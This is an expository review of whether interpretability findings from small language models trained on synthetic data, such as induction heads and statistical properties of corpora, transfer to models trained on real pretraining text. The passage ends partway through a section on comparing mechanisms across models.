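# Validating synthetic training data against real pretraining text: when interpretability findings transfer

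## What a proxy distribution is and what transfer means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of what researchers have learned about language models this way comes from small models trained on artificial data, such as number sequences, invented grammars or stories written by another model. The researchers usually wrote the rules behind the data, so they know what there was to learn. Commercial language models learn from trillions of words of web pages, books and code, which are much less tidy.

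A proxy distribution is artificial data that researchers use in place of real pretraining text to study a question in a controlled setting. The procedure that produces the data is called a generator. A finding transfers if it also holds for models trained on real text.

Researchers have long doubted that findings transfer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a study of small networks that learn operations from algebra, raises the concern that if different networks do not learn similar mechanisms, the field may be wasting much of its effort on toy models and should work directly on the models it cares about. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that a focus on toy models may reward methods that fail in settings that matter for safety. Tests of transfer so far have mostly used open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, the numbers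 that training sets. Their results may not hold for the largest commercial models, which are far bigger.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. The context is the earlier tokens available for the prediction.

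Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later work uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to what it received. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Earlier layers affect later ones through this stream, which does no processing itself. At the end, a matrix converts the vector at each position into scores for the next token.

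Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. For position i, a head computes weights A_ij over the positions j up to i. The weights add up to 1. The head then adds to the residual stream the vector

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices that the model learns. The weights determine where the information comes from, and the matrices determine what part of it moves.

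The best-known mechanism in this architecture is the induction head. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability that "sat" comes next, because "sat" followed "cat" earlier. In general, if token A was followed by B earlier in the text and the current token is A, the head attends to B and raises its probability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two steps. First, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" contains the information that the previous token was "cat". Then the induction head, in a later layer, matches the current "cat" with that information, attends to "sat" and copies it towards the output. Induction heads do not form in single-layer models because they need the output of a head in an earlier layer.

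The rule works whatever A and B are, so it can be tested cleanly on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave models a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same sequence again. For each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that came after its match in the first copy.

A high score on this test shows where a head attends, but not whether the model needs that head. Researchers test this with ablation. They set a part's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs, and measure the change in the model's predictions. The average is usually safer because a zero can push the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

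A mechanistic finding is a claim about which parts of a model compute what, for example that two particular heads complete repeated phrases. The observation that the model completes repeated phrases is only a finding about its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues treat every mechanistic claim as a hypothesis until it has predicted something, such as the effect of an ablation.

### Why researchers use artificial data

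Nobody can list the rules that produced a web page, so nobody can say exactly what an ideal model would compute when predicting the next word on it. Researchers can do this for synthetic text because they know the rules that generated it. For example, if a grammar produced a sentence, they have the sentence's parse tree and can check whether the model's internal vectors encode it.

A generator also lets a researcher remove one property without changing the rest. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) builds two generators with the same surface statistics (word frequencies, counts of short word sequences, and lengths). One makes a hidden choice once per sequence that influences tokens in every segment. The other is a matched control without the hidden choice, so if models trained on the two differ,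 the hidden choice is the reason. Real text rarely allows this, because removing a document's topic would also change its words.

Synthetic tasks also take far less compute than pretraining on real text. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) puts one run on small synthetic tasks at about 10 to 128 hours on a single graphics processor. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of web text took about 40,000 hours on faster processors, or roughly $100,000. Smaller runs on real text are a poor substitute because their results vary too much by chance. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a different random initialization or data order can move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, while the gains that architecture researchers look for at that scale are often about 2 points.

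Allen-Zhu compares synthetic tasks to the frictionless planes of physics. The comparison is fair, but physicists know how to add friction back into the calculation, while nobody has an equation for what real text adds to a synthetic task. Each finding therefore needs its own test.

### From feature vectors to machine-written stories

The most abstract proxies contain no text and not even sequences. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the data are vectors f of M invented features, most of them zero at any one time. A small network squeezes each vector into N dimensions, fewer than M, and then reconstructs it. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025):

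x = W f,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here W is an N × M matrix, b is a vector of offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The experiment is about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The experiment keeps little of language beyond the idea that many features exist and few are active at once.

Regression and recall tasks use sequences. In a regression task, the sequence lists input-output pairs that follow a rule, and the model has to apply that rule to one more input. The rule changes from one sequence to the next. In associative recall, the sequence lists keys and values, and the model has to return the value for a given key. Harder versions chain the look-ups. Allen-Zhu's synthetic playground, a set of small pretraining tasks that each isolate one skill, includes a task whose answer lies up to 16 links along a chain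 given in the input.

Markov chains produce sequences that look more like text. The generator samples each token from a table of probabilities that depend on the previous token or the last few. If the table is fixed, the generator is flat, because no hidden choice connects distant parts of a document. A grammar can be hierarchical. In Rohweder and colleagues' grammar, a document expands into segments, segments into sentences, and sentences into subjects, verbs and objects. Each document also has its own preferred "words", although these are still only numbers.

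Semi-natural data are generated using statistics from real text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) counted how often each token follows another in a large web corpus, then sampled new sequences from those counts while controlling how often token pairs repeated. The resulting text has realistic token pairs but makes no sense.

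Among proxy distributions, stories written by language models are the closest to real pretraining text. Eldan and Li created TinyStories in 2023 by prompting large models, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) cites it as early evidence that such text can train small models from scratch. The stories have grammar, characters and events. But nobody can write down the rules that generated them, so, as with real text, researchers have no answer key to check their findings against. They lose some of the control that made artificial data attractive.

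### Faithful to which finding

A proxy is good enough for a given finding if it keeps the statistics the mechanism depends on, whatever else it drops. The closest proxy is therefore not necessarily the best one.

Whether a plain word-pair table is a good proxy depends on the finding being tested. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn how likely each token is to follow another. A fixed table of these probabilities is enough to study that behavior. The same table is unsuitable for studying induction heads. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explains that each next token depends only on fixed probabilities, so a sequence often has no consistent repeated pattern for the head to use. In text about machine learning, by contrast, "neural" is repeatedly followed by "network".

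Bietti and colleagues had already repaired the table by adding trigger tokens. Within a sequence, the same output token always follows a given trigger. Two-layer transformers trained on these data do learn the induction circuit, even though the text between the triggers is still gibberish.

The definition is somewhat circular, because judging whether a proxy is faithful requires knowing what the mechanism depends on, and that is often what the experiment was meant to discover. Researchers get around this by varying the generator. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on semi-natural data, changing how often the first token of an earlier pair recurs and how reliably the second token follows it again. Induction heads failed to form if either value was too low. Anyone who wants to study these heads on a new proxy can measure both values first.

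### Three gaps

A finding may fail to transfer for reasons other than the data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A small synthetic experiment usually differs from a real model in several respects at once, so it helps to separate differences in data from differences in model size and in the length or manner of training.

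Isolating the data gap requires training identical models in the same way on different data. Rohweder and colleagues did this with a flat table and a grammar. For real text, they used OLMo-1B, an open model trained by another group, so the training recipe may account for part of any difference between it and their own models.

A finding from a small model can fail to hold in a larger one even when both are trained on natural text. Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, all trained on natural text. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model solves a task after seeing a few worked examples in its input. At 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Above 1 billion, removing induction heads while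 keeping the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy little more than removing heads at random.

Other findings are more consistent across models. Aoyama and colleagues could predict when induction heads form using only batch size (the number of sequences per training step) and context length, for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Trott examined nine training runs at each of four model sizes and found that heads that attend to the previous token appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens at every size, though somewhat earlier in the larger models.

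How a model is trained can keep a mechanism from appearing. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in models trained on ordinary web text when the context was 16 tokens or fewer. Training length also matters, though the evidence is less clear. Allen-Zhu's comparisons of architectures at 1.3 billion parameters showed almost no differences after 100 billion tokens and clear differences after a trillion. The longer runs also used a richer corpus, so length may not be the whole explanation.

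Training a small model on real text is the most useful way to tell these gaps apart. If a finding from the proxy fails in that model, with size and training unchanged, the change in data is the cause. If the finding holds in that model but fails in a larger one, the data are probably not the cause.

### What exactly is supposed to transfer

The claim that a mechanism exists is the easiest to transfer. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in transformers of many sizes. Trott's minimum standard for calling two mechanisms the same requires only that parts of both models perform the same function, regardless of their location. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect it to match between models.

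Claims about when a mechanism forms transfer less reliably. Olsson and colleagues found the sudden improvement that accompanies induction heads at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, while Aoyama and Wilcox found it anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion. Aoyama and colleagues tested only whether the heads formed on their synthetic data, because its smaller vocabulary was likely to change when they formed.

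A causal claim is that some property of the data produces the mechanism. Training on synthetic data can show that the property is sufficient, but a model trained on real text might acquire the same mechanism in another way. Checking this requires an intervention on real text. Aoyama and colleagues intervened by selecting passages with more or fewer repeated word pairs. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, as the artificial data would suggest, but did not significantly change when they formed.

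Importance is harder still to establish, because a mechanism can be present without mattering much. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short snippets of random tokens, each followed by its own copy, into natural training text. Models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters showed more induction activity but no consistent gain in few-shot performance. When the researchers removed the strongest induction heads, performance fell most, in relative terms, in the models trained only on natural text.

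The measure of importance also has to stay the same. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning (the use of earlier text to improve later predictions) by the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that this measure differs substantially from few-shot accuracy. Even on their own measure, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, though they had causal evidence for small models without MLPs.

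Claims that one architecture is better than another are easier to transfer in one respect, because only the ranking has to hold on real text. But the test has to be able to show a difference. Nearly all of Allen-Zhu's models scored close to chance on a two-step question about birth years, even after a trillion tokens, so those scores don't show which design would learn the skill better. Interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions, are also harder to rank on real models. A researcher can score a tool against the true features on artificial data, but nobody has a list of those features for a real language model.

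## Comparing the statistics of a synthetic corpus and a real one

To check whether a synthetic corpus keeps the statistics that a mechanism depends on, a researcher has to measure them in both that corpus and real text. The simplest statistics are counts of single words. Others are counts of short sequences, or measures of how strongly words depend on each other across a sentence or a whole document. A model can learn very different computations from two corpora even when all the simple counts match.

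### Word frequencies and vocabulary

Rank the words of a corpus from the most frequent to the least. In natural text, the frequency of the word at rank k is roughly

f(k) ∝ k^(−s)

with an exponent s close to 1, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. This is Zipf's law. Heaps' law describes vocabulary growth. The number of distinct words V in a text of m words grows as

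V(m) ∝ m^b

with b below 1. Long texts keep introducing new words, but at a falling rate. If b were 0.5, a text four times as long would contain only twice as many distinct words.

Zipf's law and Heaps' law are easy to satisfy. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) found both in text generated by LSTMs, a type of network that was common before transformers. Shuffling the words of a novel doesn't change its Zipf exponent, and neither does replacing each distinct word with its own arbitrary number. The exponent also doesn't depend on which words hold which ranks, so it can have the same value for a corpus of recipes and a corpus of court rulings.

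Comparing the words themselves requires a distance between distributions. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, use two. For quantities with an order, such as document length, they take the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

D = max_y |P₁(y) − P₂(y)|

which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Words have no natural order, so for them they use total variation distance. In its usual form this is half the sum of |p₁(w) − p₂(w)| over all words w. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for corpora with no word in common. Many studies instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)], which is the extra loss from predicting the words of corpus p with the frequencies of corpus q. It becomes infinite if q lacks a word that p contains.

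Any two finite samples differ a little by chance. A permutation test pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the observed one. The test is of little use with large corpora. Meister and Cotterell drew a million texts from each model and warned that at that size nearly every difference would be statistically significant, however trivial. The size of the distance is more informative, especially when compared with the distance between two samples of real text.

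In the same experiments, on models trained on Wikipedia, nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, came closer to real vocabulary growth than sampling from the full distribution did. The statistics of a machine-written corpus therefore depend on the sampling settings as well as the model.

### Short sequences and conditional entropy

Counts of n adjacent tokens, or n-grams, capture some word order. Conditional entropy shows how much that order helps with prediction:

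H_n = E[−log P(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n)]

The conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens is the lowest loss that any model could reach if it saw only those n tokens. It cannot rise as n grows. In a Markov chain it stops falling once n covers the chain's memory, while in real text it keeps falling even when n is large.

Counting cannot give H_n for long contexts, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated it with trained models instead. A model's loss with n tokens of context cannot be lower than H_n, so they trained models on more and more data and used the levels at which the losses settled as estimates. The gap between the entropy and its limit shrank roughly as n^(−γ), with γ = 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText-103,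 a collection of Wikipedia articles. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the data. The measured value also depends on the tokenizer and the method of estimating entropy. An earlier estimate, from mostly news text read character by character, was 0.23. A comparison between a proxy and real text should therefore use the same tokenizer and method for both.

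Entropy measures only how much the context helps, so two corpora can have the same H_1 even if a model needs quite different information to predict each one well.

### Two sources with the same pair counts

Two sources produce documents using only the symbols x and y. The topic source picks one of two topics at random for each document, then draws each symbol independently. The probability of x is 0.9 under one topic and 0.1 under the other. The chain source picks the first symbol at random, then repeats the previous symbol with probability 0.82 at each step.

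In both corpora, x makes up half the tokens. Two neighbouring tokens from the topic source match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, as in the chain source. The counts of all four adjacent pairs are therefore the same in both corpora.

The sources' match rates differ at larger distances. In the topic source, two tokens in the same document match 82% of the time at any distance. In the chain source, tokens at distance d match with probability ½(1 + 0.64^d), where 0.64 is 0.82 − 0.18. At ten tokens, that is about 50.6%, barely above chance.

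| Statistic | Topic source | Chain source |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of x | 50% | 50% |
| Neighbouring tokens match | 82% | 82% |
| Entropy given the last token | 0.68 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Frequency of the triple x y x | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Tokens ten apart match | 82% | 50.6% |
| Entropy given a very long context | 0.47 bits | 0.68 bits |

The best way to predict the next token from the topic source is to count the tokens so far. After n_x tokens of x and n_y of y, the odds that the document has the x-heavy topic are 9 to the power n_x − n_y, whatever order the tokens came in. For the chain source, only the last token matters. If a document begins x x x x x y, an ideal model of the topic source gives x a 90% chance of coming next, while an ideal model of the chain source gives y an 82% chance. A transformer needs attention over the whole context to count the tokens, but it can predict the chain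 source without attention.

A researcher who compared only the counts of adjacent pairs would accept either source as a proxy for the other. Counting triples would reveal the mistake, and is feasible in this two-symbol example because there are only eight. GPT-2's vocabulary forms more than 100 trillion triples, most of which appear in no corpus. The practical alternative is to count pairs of tokens at increasing distances.

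### Dependence at a distance

The mutual information between two tokens d positions apart is

I(d) = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens a and b. It measures how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. For the topic source it is 0.32 bits at every distance. The chain source starts at the same value, but each extra token multiplies it by about 0.41, and at ten tokens it is about 0.0001 bits.

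Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, proved that this kind of decay is typical. If a Markov chain can move between all its states and does not cycle, its mutual information falls exponentially with distance. The result also covers hidden Markov models, in which an unseen chain generates the visible symbols. If a chain can get stuck in one part of its state space, its mutual information may stay constant, as in the topic source, whose hidden topic never changes. They also showed that no Markov chain produces a power law.

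In English and French text, the dependence between two symbols falls roughly as a power law in the distance between them, much more slowly than an exponential. A grammar can explain this. In a toy version, each symbol expands into q new ones, and the expansion repeats at every level. Two symbols d places apart typically share an ancestor about log_q d levels up the tree. The dependence shrinks by a constant factor per level, so it declines exponentially in log d, which is a power law in d.

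However, a power law does not prove that text has such a tree. Lin and Tegmark worked with characters, and much of the long-range information in their samples seemed to come from web markup in the Wikipedia text and from poems in the French text. A grammar also does not guarantee long-range dependence, since one that generates each sentence separately produces none beyond the end of the sentence. In *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018) ran three tests of long memory on text from n-gram models, a probabilistic grammar, several other statistical models and neural networks. Only the neural networks' text showed the long memory of natural language, and only to a limited degree.

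Clustering offers a simpler check. A character's name may fill one chapter of a novel and hardly appear in the next. To measure this, a researcher cuts the text into windows of equal length and compares each word's average count per window, μ, with the standard deviation of that count, σ. Across words,

σ ∝ μ^a

where a is about 0.5 if words fall independently and higher if they cluster. In documents of 100 tokens, the count of x has a standard deviation of 5 if every token is a fair coin toss, about 11 in the chain source and about 40 in the topic source. A high value does not reveal the cause of the clustering, which could be a topic, a list or a duplicated paragraph. It also gives no information about whether one repeated word predicts the next, which matters for induction heads.

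Mutual information reduces each distance to one number and so hides which words go together. The covariance of co-occurrence keeps that information in a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens μ and ν:

C(n)_{μν} = P(x_i = μ, x_{i+n} = ν) − P(μ)P(ν)

Cagnetta and colleagues summarized each matrix by its largest singular value, which measures its strongest pattern. It fell as n^(−β), with β = 0.88 for TinyStories and 0.94 for WikiText. The TinyStories curve followed one power law over a wide range of distances, but the WikiText curve changed slope, and the fit covers only distances up to about 32 tokens. The exponents are within each other's margins of error, so reporting β alone would hide the clearest difference between the two curves. (A related covariance, between the words of a document regardless of position, affects how models arrange features in space.)

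Any statistic based on pairs of positions can miss a dependence among three. For example, a sequence of bits might come in groups of three, in which the first two are random and the third is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two bits are independent, so mutual information and covariance are zero at every distance, even though the first two bits in each group determine the third.

Syntax contains many dependencies of this kind, and measuring them requires some knowledge of the structure. With a synthetic grammar, the researcher already has the parse trees. For real text, software can label each word's part of speech, and the researcher can count sequences of labels such as "determiner, adjective, noun". These counts detect stock sentence patterns but not how the patterns nest. Topics need a separate check, because a document can consist of well-formed sentences and still have no coherent topic.

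### Matched copies of real text

The statistics so far describe a corpus, but they do not show which of its properties a model uses. Researchers can test this with matched copies, which keep the statistics of real text up to a chosen order and are otherwise as random as possible. To make a copy that keeps the pair statistics, a researcher samples from pair counts, as Aoyama and colleagues did for their semi-natural data, but does not control repetition as they did. Applying this procedure to the topic source produces exactly the chain source.

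Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give two criteria for saying that a model uses only low-order statistics. Grafting the low-order statistics of one class onto examples of another should make the model assign those examples to the first class. Deleting the higher-order statistics should not make the model perform worse. They tested both criteria on image classifiers. Early in training, one classifier assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had grafted on, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

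The language experiments covered only deletion. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many saved checkpoints. The models were tested on text sampled to match the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, only in its single-token or token-pair frequencies. Loss on this text fell quickly to a low between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000, although the models were still improving on real text. The natural explanation is that Pythia first learned the frequencies of tokens and pairs, then came to rely on wider context, which the sampled text lacks.

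Later in training, the loss on the copies fell again, at least in the larger models. By then the 12-billion-parameter model predicted later tokens in a copy better than earlier ones. This correlational evidence suggests that the model was using the context to work out what kind of text it had been given. Low loss on a pair copy could therefore mean either that the model knows only pairs or that it is flexible enough to adapt to strange text. Measuring the loss at each position helps to distinguish the two.

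N-gram copies keep only dependences between close neighbours. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how many tokens can interact at once, wherever they are in the sentence. Its copies come from a simplified transformer whose attention weights do not depend on the input. With a squaring operation between layers, n layers can capture interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so two, four and six layers give limits of 3, 9 and 33. With a limit of 3, the model produced sentences such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

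The researchers trained ordinary transformers on TinyStories and tested them on the copies during training. For a BERT-type model, which fills in missing words, loss on the 3-token copy stopped improving first, followed by loss on the 9-token copy after about 30,000 steps. Loss on the 33-token copy kept falling until the end of training. The order was the same for a small GPT-style model and for a BERT-type model trained on WikiText. The copies are imperfect because each began as a real sentence that a random procedure altered word by word, and may retain traces of it. However, the researchers checked that running the procedure for longer made little difference.

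Testing on a copy shows what structure a model trained on real text can do without, whereas training on a copy shows what a mechanism needs in order to form. If the mechanism forms in a model trained on a pair copy, it did not need any of the structure that the copy dropped. If it does not form, something in that structure was necessary, but the experiment cannot identify what, because the copy removed everything above pairs at once. A matched control that drops a single property, like the one Rohweder and colleagues built, can show whether that property is necessary.

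### From text statistics to learning curves

If the statistics of a corpus determine how models learn from it, they should predict something measurable about training. Cagnetta and colleagues derived how fast loss falls as the amount of training data grows, from the exponents β and γ alone. With P training tokens, chance adds noise of about P^(−1/2) to each measured covariance. A dependence at distance n is detectable only if it is stronger than that noise. Since its strength falls as n^(−β), the furthest usable distance is

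n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

A model that makes good use of everything within this distance has a loss close to the conditional entropy at n*. Substituting n* into the power law for entropy gives

loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, so ten times more data should cut the reducible part of the loss by about 35% on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText. The measured learning curves agreed with both predictions. The usable distance in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, so they support the theory only at the scale of a few sentences. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within that distance, which the researchers expect to be false for shallow networks.

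A synthetic corpus whose learning curve looks like that of real text may not resemble real text. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks around a random network of about 8,000 points. The walks contain no power laws, yet the loss fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data.

They also simplified real text in stages, starting from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. One dataset kept only FineWeb-Edu's token pairs, minus the rarest, and others were sampled from transformers with one, two or four layers trained on the original text. The table gives the results for two-layer transformers trained on each dataset. The exponents describe how fast loss falls as the model or the dataset grows.

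| Training data | Estimated entropy per token | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs only | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Samples from a one-layer model | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Samples from a two-layer model | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The data-scaling exponent hardly distinguishes real text from gibberish with matching pair frequencies. The model-size exponent does, but it is about the same for real text and the output of a two-layer model, even though the two have very different entropies. Samples from the four-layer model gave nearly the same results as samples from the two-layer model, probably because the two-layer transformers trained on them could not capture the difference. Testing a proxy by training a small model on it can therefore make the proxy look better than it is.

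### Corpora written by language models

Interpretability researchers often train small models on TinyStories because its language is simple and fluent, but the dataset is also very repetitive. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain "Once upon a time" and 28% contain "there was a little".

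Such phrases affect the models trained on them. The same researchers trained single-layer models on TinyStories and on their own corpus, then identified which tokens most strongly promoted which others. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was from the start of the text to "once". Stray characters from faulty text encoding accounted for roughly 6 to 10% of the unusually strong links. Someone studying the TinyStories model could easily mistake these quirks of the dataset for facts about how models represent language.

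SimpleStories, a corpus built to replace TinyStories, has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese. Each prompt to the generating model specified a topic, a theme, a style and a narrative feature, as well as the first letter and part of speech of the opening word. The most common four-word phrase in the corpus, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of stories. The stories also compress less well than those in TinyStories, which indicates less repetition, and they resemble each other less. Every story in TinyStories contains at least one of the hundred most common sequences of six part-of-speech labels in its corpus, compared with 89% of stories in SimpleStories.

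All of these comparisons are with TinyStories. Finke and colleagues remark that phrase frequencies in both corpora roughly follow Zipf's law, as others have found in natural text, but they did not run their diversity measures on a human-written corpus. They also did not measure mutual information at a distance or the decay of conditional entropy. Their results show that SimpleStories is more varied than TinyStories, but this does not make it more like real text, since a corpus of random words would score higher than both on most measures of diversity.

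SimpleStories has an advantage over web text because its prompt settings serve as labels, so a researcher knows a hidden choice that shaped the whole story, much like the topic in the topic source. These labels are noisy. A language model given only the story identified the topic correctly 49% of the time, and the theme, style and narrative feature between 14% and 23% of the time, all better than guessing.

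According to the exponents from Cagnetta and colleagues, entropy falls faster with context in TinyStories than in the human-written WikiText, by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. But TinyStories consists of children's stories and WikiText of encyclopedia articles, so the difference may come from the genre rather than the machine author.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic corpora with real text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, but only at the level of single tokens. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web pages from Common Crawl, on synthetic text, or on mixtures of the two. The synthetic text consisted of generated textbooks and of web pages that a language model had rewritten as polished articles or as questions and answers. To explain the results, they fitted Zipf curves to each training corpus and computed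 the KL divergence between its token frequencies and those of the test texts, which came from books, papers, Wikipedia and other human sources.

Common Crawl covered more of the vocabulary than the synthetic corpora, and its word frequencies were closest to those of the test texts, but it was not the best training data. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss as web pages alone with 5 to 10 times less training. Training on textbooks alone gave notably higher loss than training on web pages. Closeness in word frequencies therefore did not predict which corpus would train the better model. The analysis did not cover word order, so a higher-order statistic might have been a better predictor. Even a corpus that lowers loss efficiently may lead models to form different mechanisms than real text does.

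Machine-written text seems most likely to differ from real text in its long-range structure. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compares long stories by four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, with books of similar length from Project Gutenberg, using 100 texts in each group. It counts repeated strings of characters. A text of n characters contains n − m + 1 strings of length m, and subtracting the number of distinct strings gives the number of repeats. For example, "banana" has five two-letter strings, of which three are distinct, so it has two repeats. In one novel of nearly 600,000 characters, repeats continued up to strings of almost 60 characters. When Tanaka-Ishii shuffled the text, the repeats disappeared at much shorter lengths.

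Tanaka-Ishii used these repeats to estimate how quickly the variety of strings grows as they get longer. Slow growth suggests that a text keeps reusing and recombining its earlier material. The average growth rate was about the same for human books of very different lengths. It was higher for stories written by newer models than for those written by older ones, and for GPT-5 it was well above the human level. The machine-written stories were also more alike than the human ones. The length of the longest repeat, a cruder statistic, would not have revealed most of these differences, because GPT-5's average length was close to the human one.

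These findings may not apply to TinyStories or SimpleStories. The shortest texts in the comparison averaged about 35,000 characters. A TinyStories story has about 175 words, which is too short for the same kind of long-range reuse.

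## Deciding whether two models share a mechanism

A synthetic corpus can match real text on every statistic that seems to matter and still produce a model with a different mechanism. To show that a finding transfers, researchers also have to find the same mechanism in a model trained on real text. The two mechanisms will never match exactly, because even two training runs on identical data end with different parameters, so researchers have to decide which similarities count.

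### Five axes of correspondence

Trott proposes five axes along which a claim about one model's mechanism may also hold for another, and tests the idea on 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token.

| Axis | What the two models have in common | Result for 1-back heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some part of each model does the same job | Tested only by where heads attend |
| Developmental | The parts appear at a similar point in training | Strong agreement |
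| Positional | The parts sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Weak agreement |
| Relational | The parts interact with other parts in the same way | Not tested |
| Configurational | The parts occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations | Not tested |

Induction heads meet several criteria for a shared mechanism. They appear in models of many sizes and form at similar times in training and at similar relative depths. Each works with a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

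The test covered nine versions, trained from different random seeds, at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott ran 16 checkpoints of every version on ten English stories and gave each head h a score for each sentence of n tokens:

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i − 1)

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is head h's attention from token i to the previous token, so R_h is the average share of attention that goes one token back. The timing analysis tracked the highest score in each model.

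The timing was very regular. A single curve fitted to all seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. Over training, scores had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, climb and level off will correlate strongly, so the shared timing of the rise, at roughly 2 billion tokens, is better evidence than these correlations. Scores rose more steeply and peaked higher in larger models.

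The position of the heads was much less regular. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across model sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same pattern for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words. Across seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia, the ability developed on a consistent schedule, but the layer with the key heads varied.

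Trott did not ablate any heads, so the heads' contribution to predictions remains unknown. All 36 models learned from the same corpus, so the results show how much models can differ when the data stay the same, but not whether 1-back heads also form in models trained on other data. Finding a mechanism in layer 3 of a model trained on synthetic data and in layer 4 of one trained on real text is no evidence against transfer, because changing only the seed can produce the same shift.

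All five axes assume that the researcher can describe the mechanism. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a test that does not require a description of the algorithm. They alter parts of a model that play no role in a task, which gives a variant that must still solve the task in the same way. Then they check whether the model's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. They do this for both models, n times each, and count the number of times s that the variant is closer:

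congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

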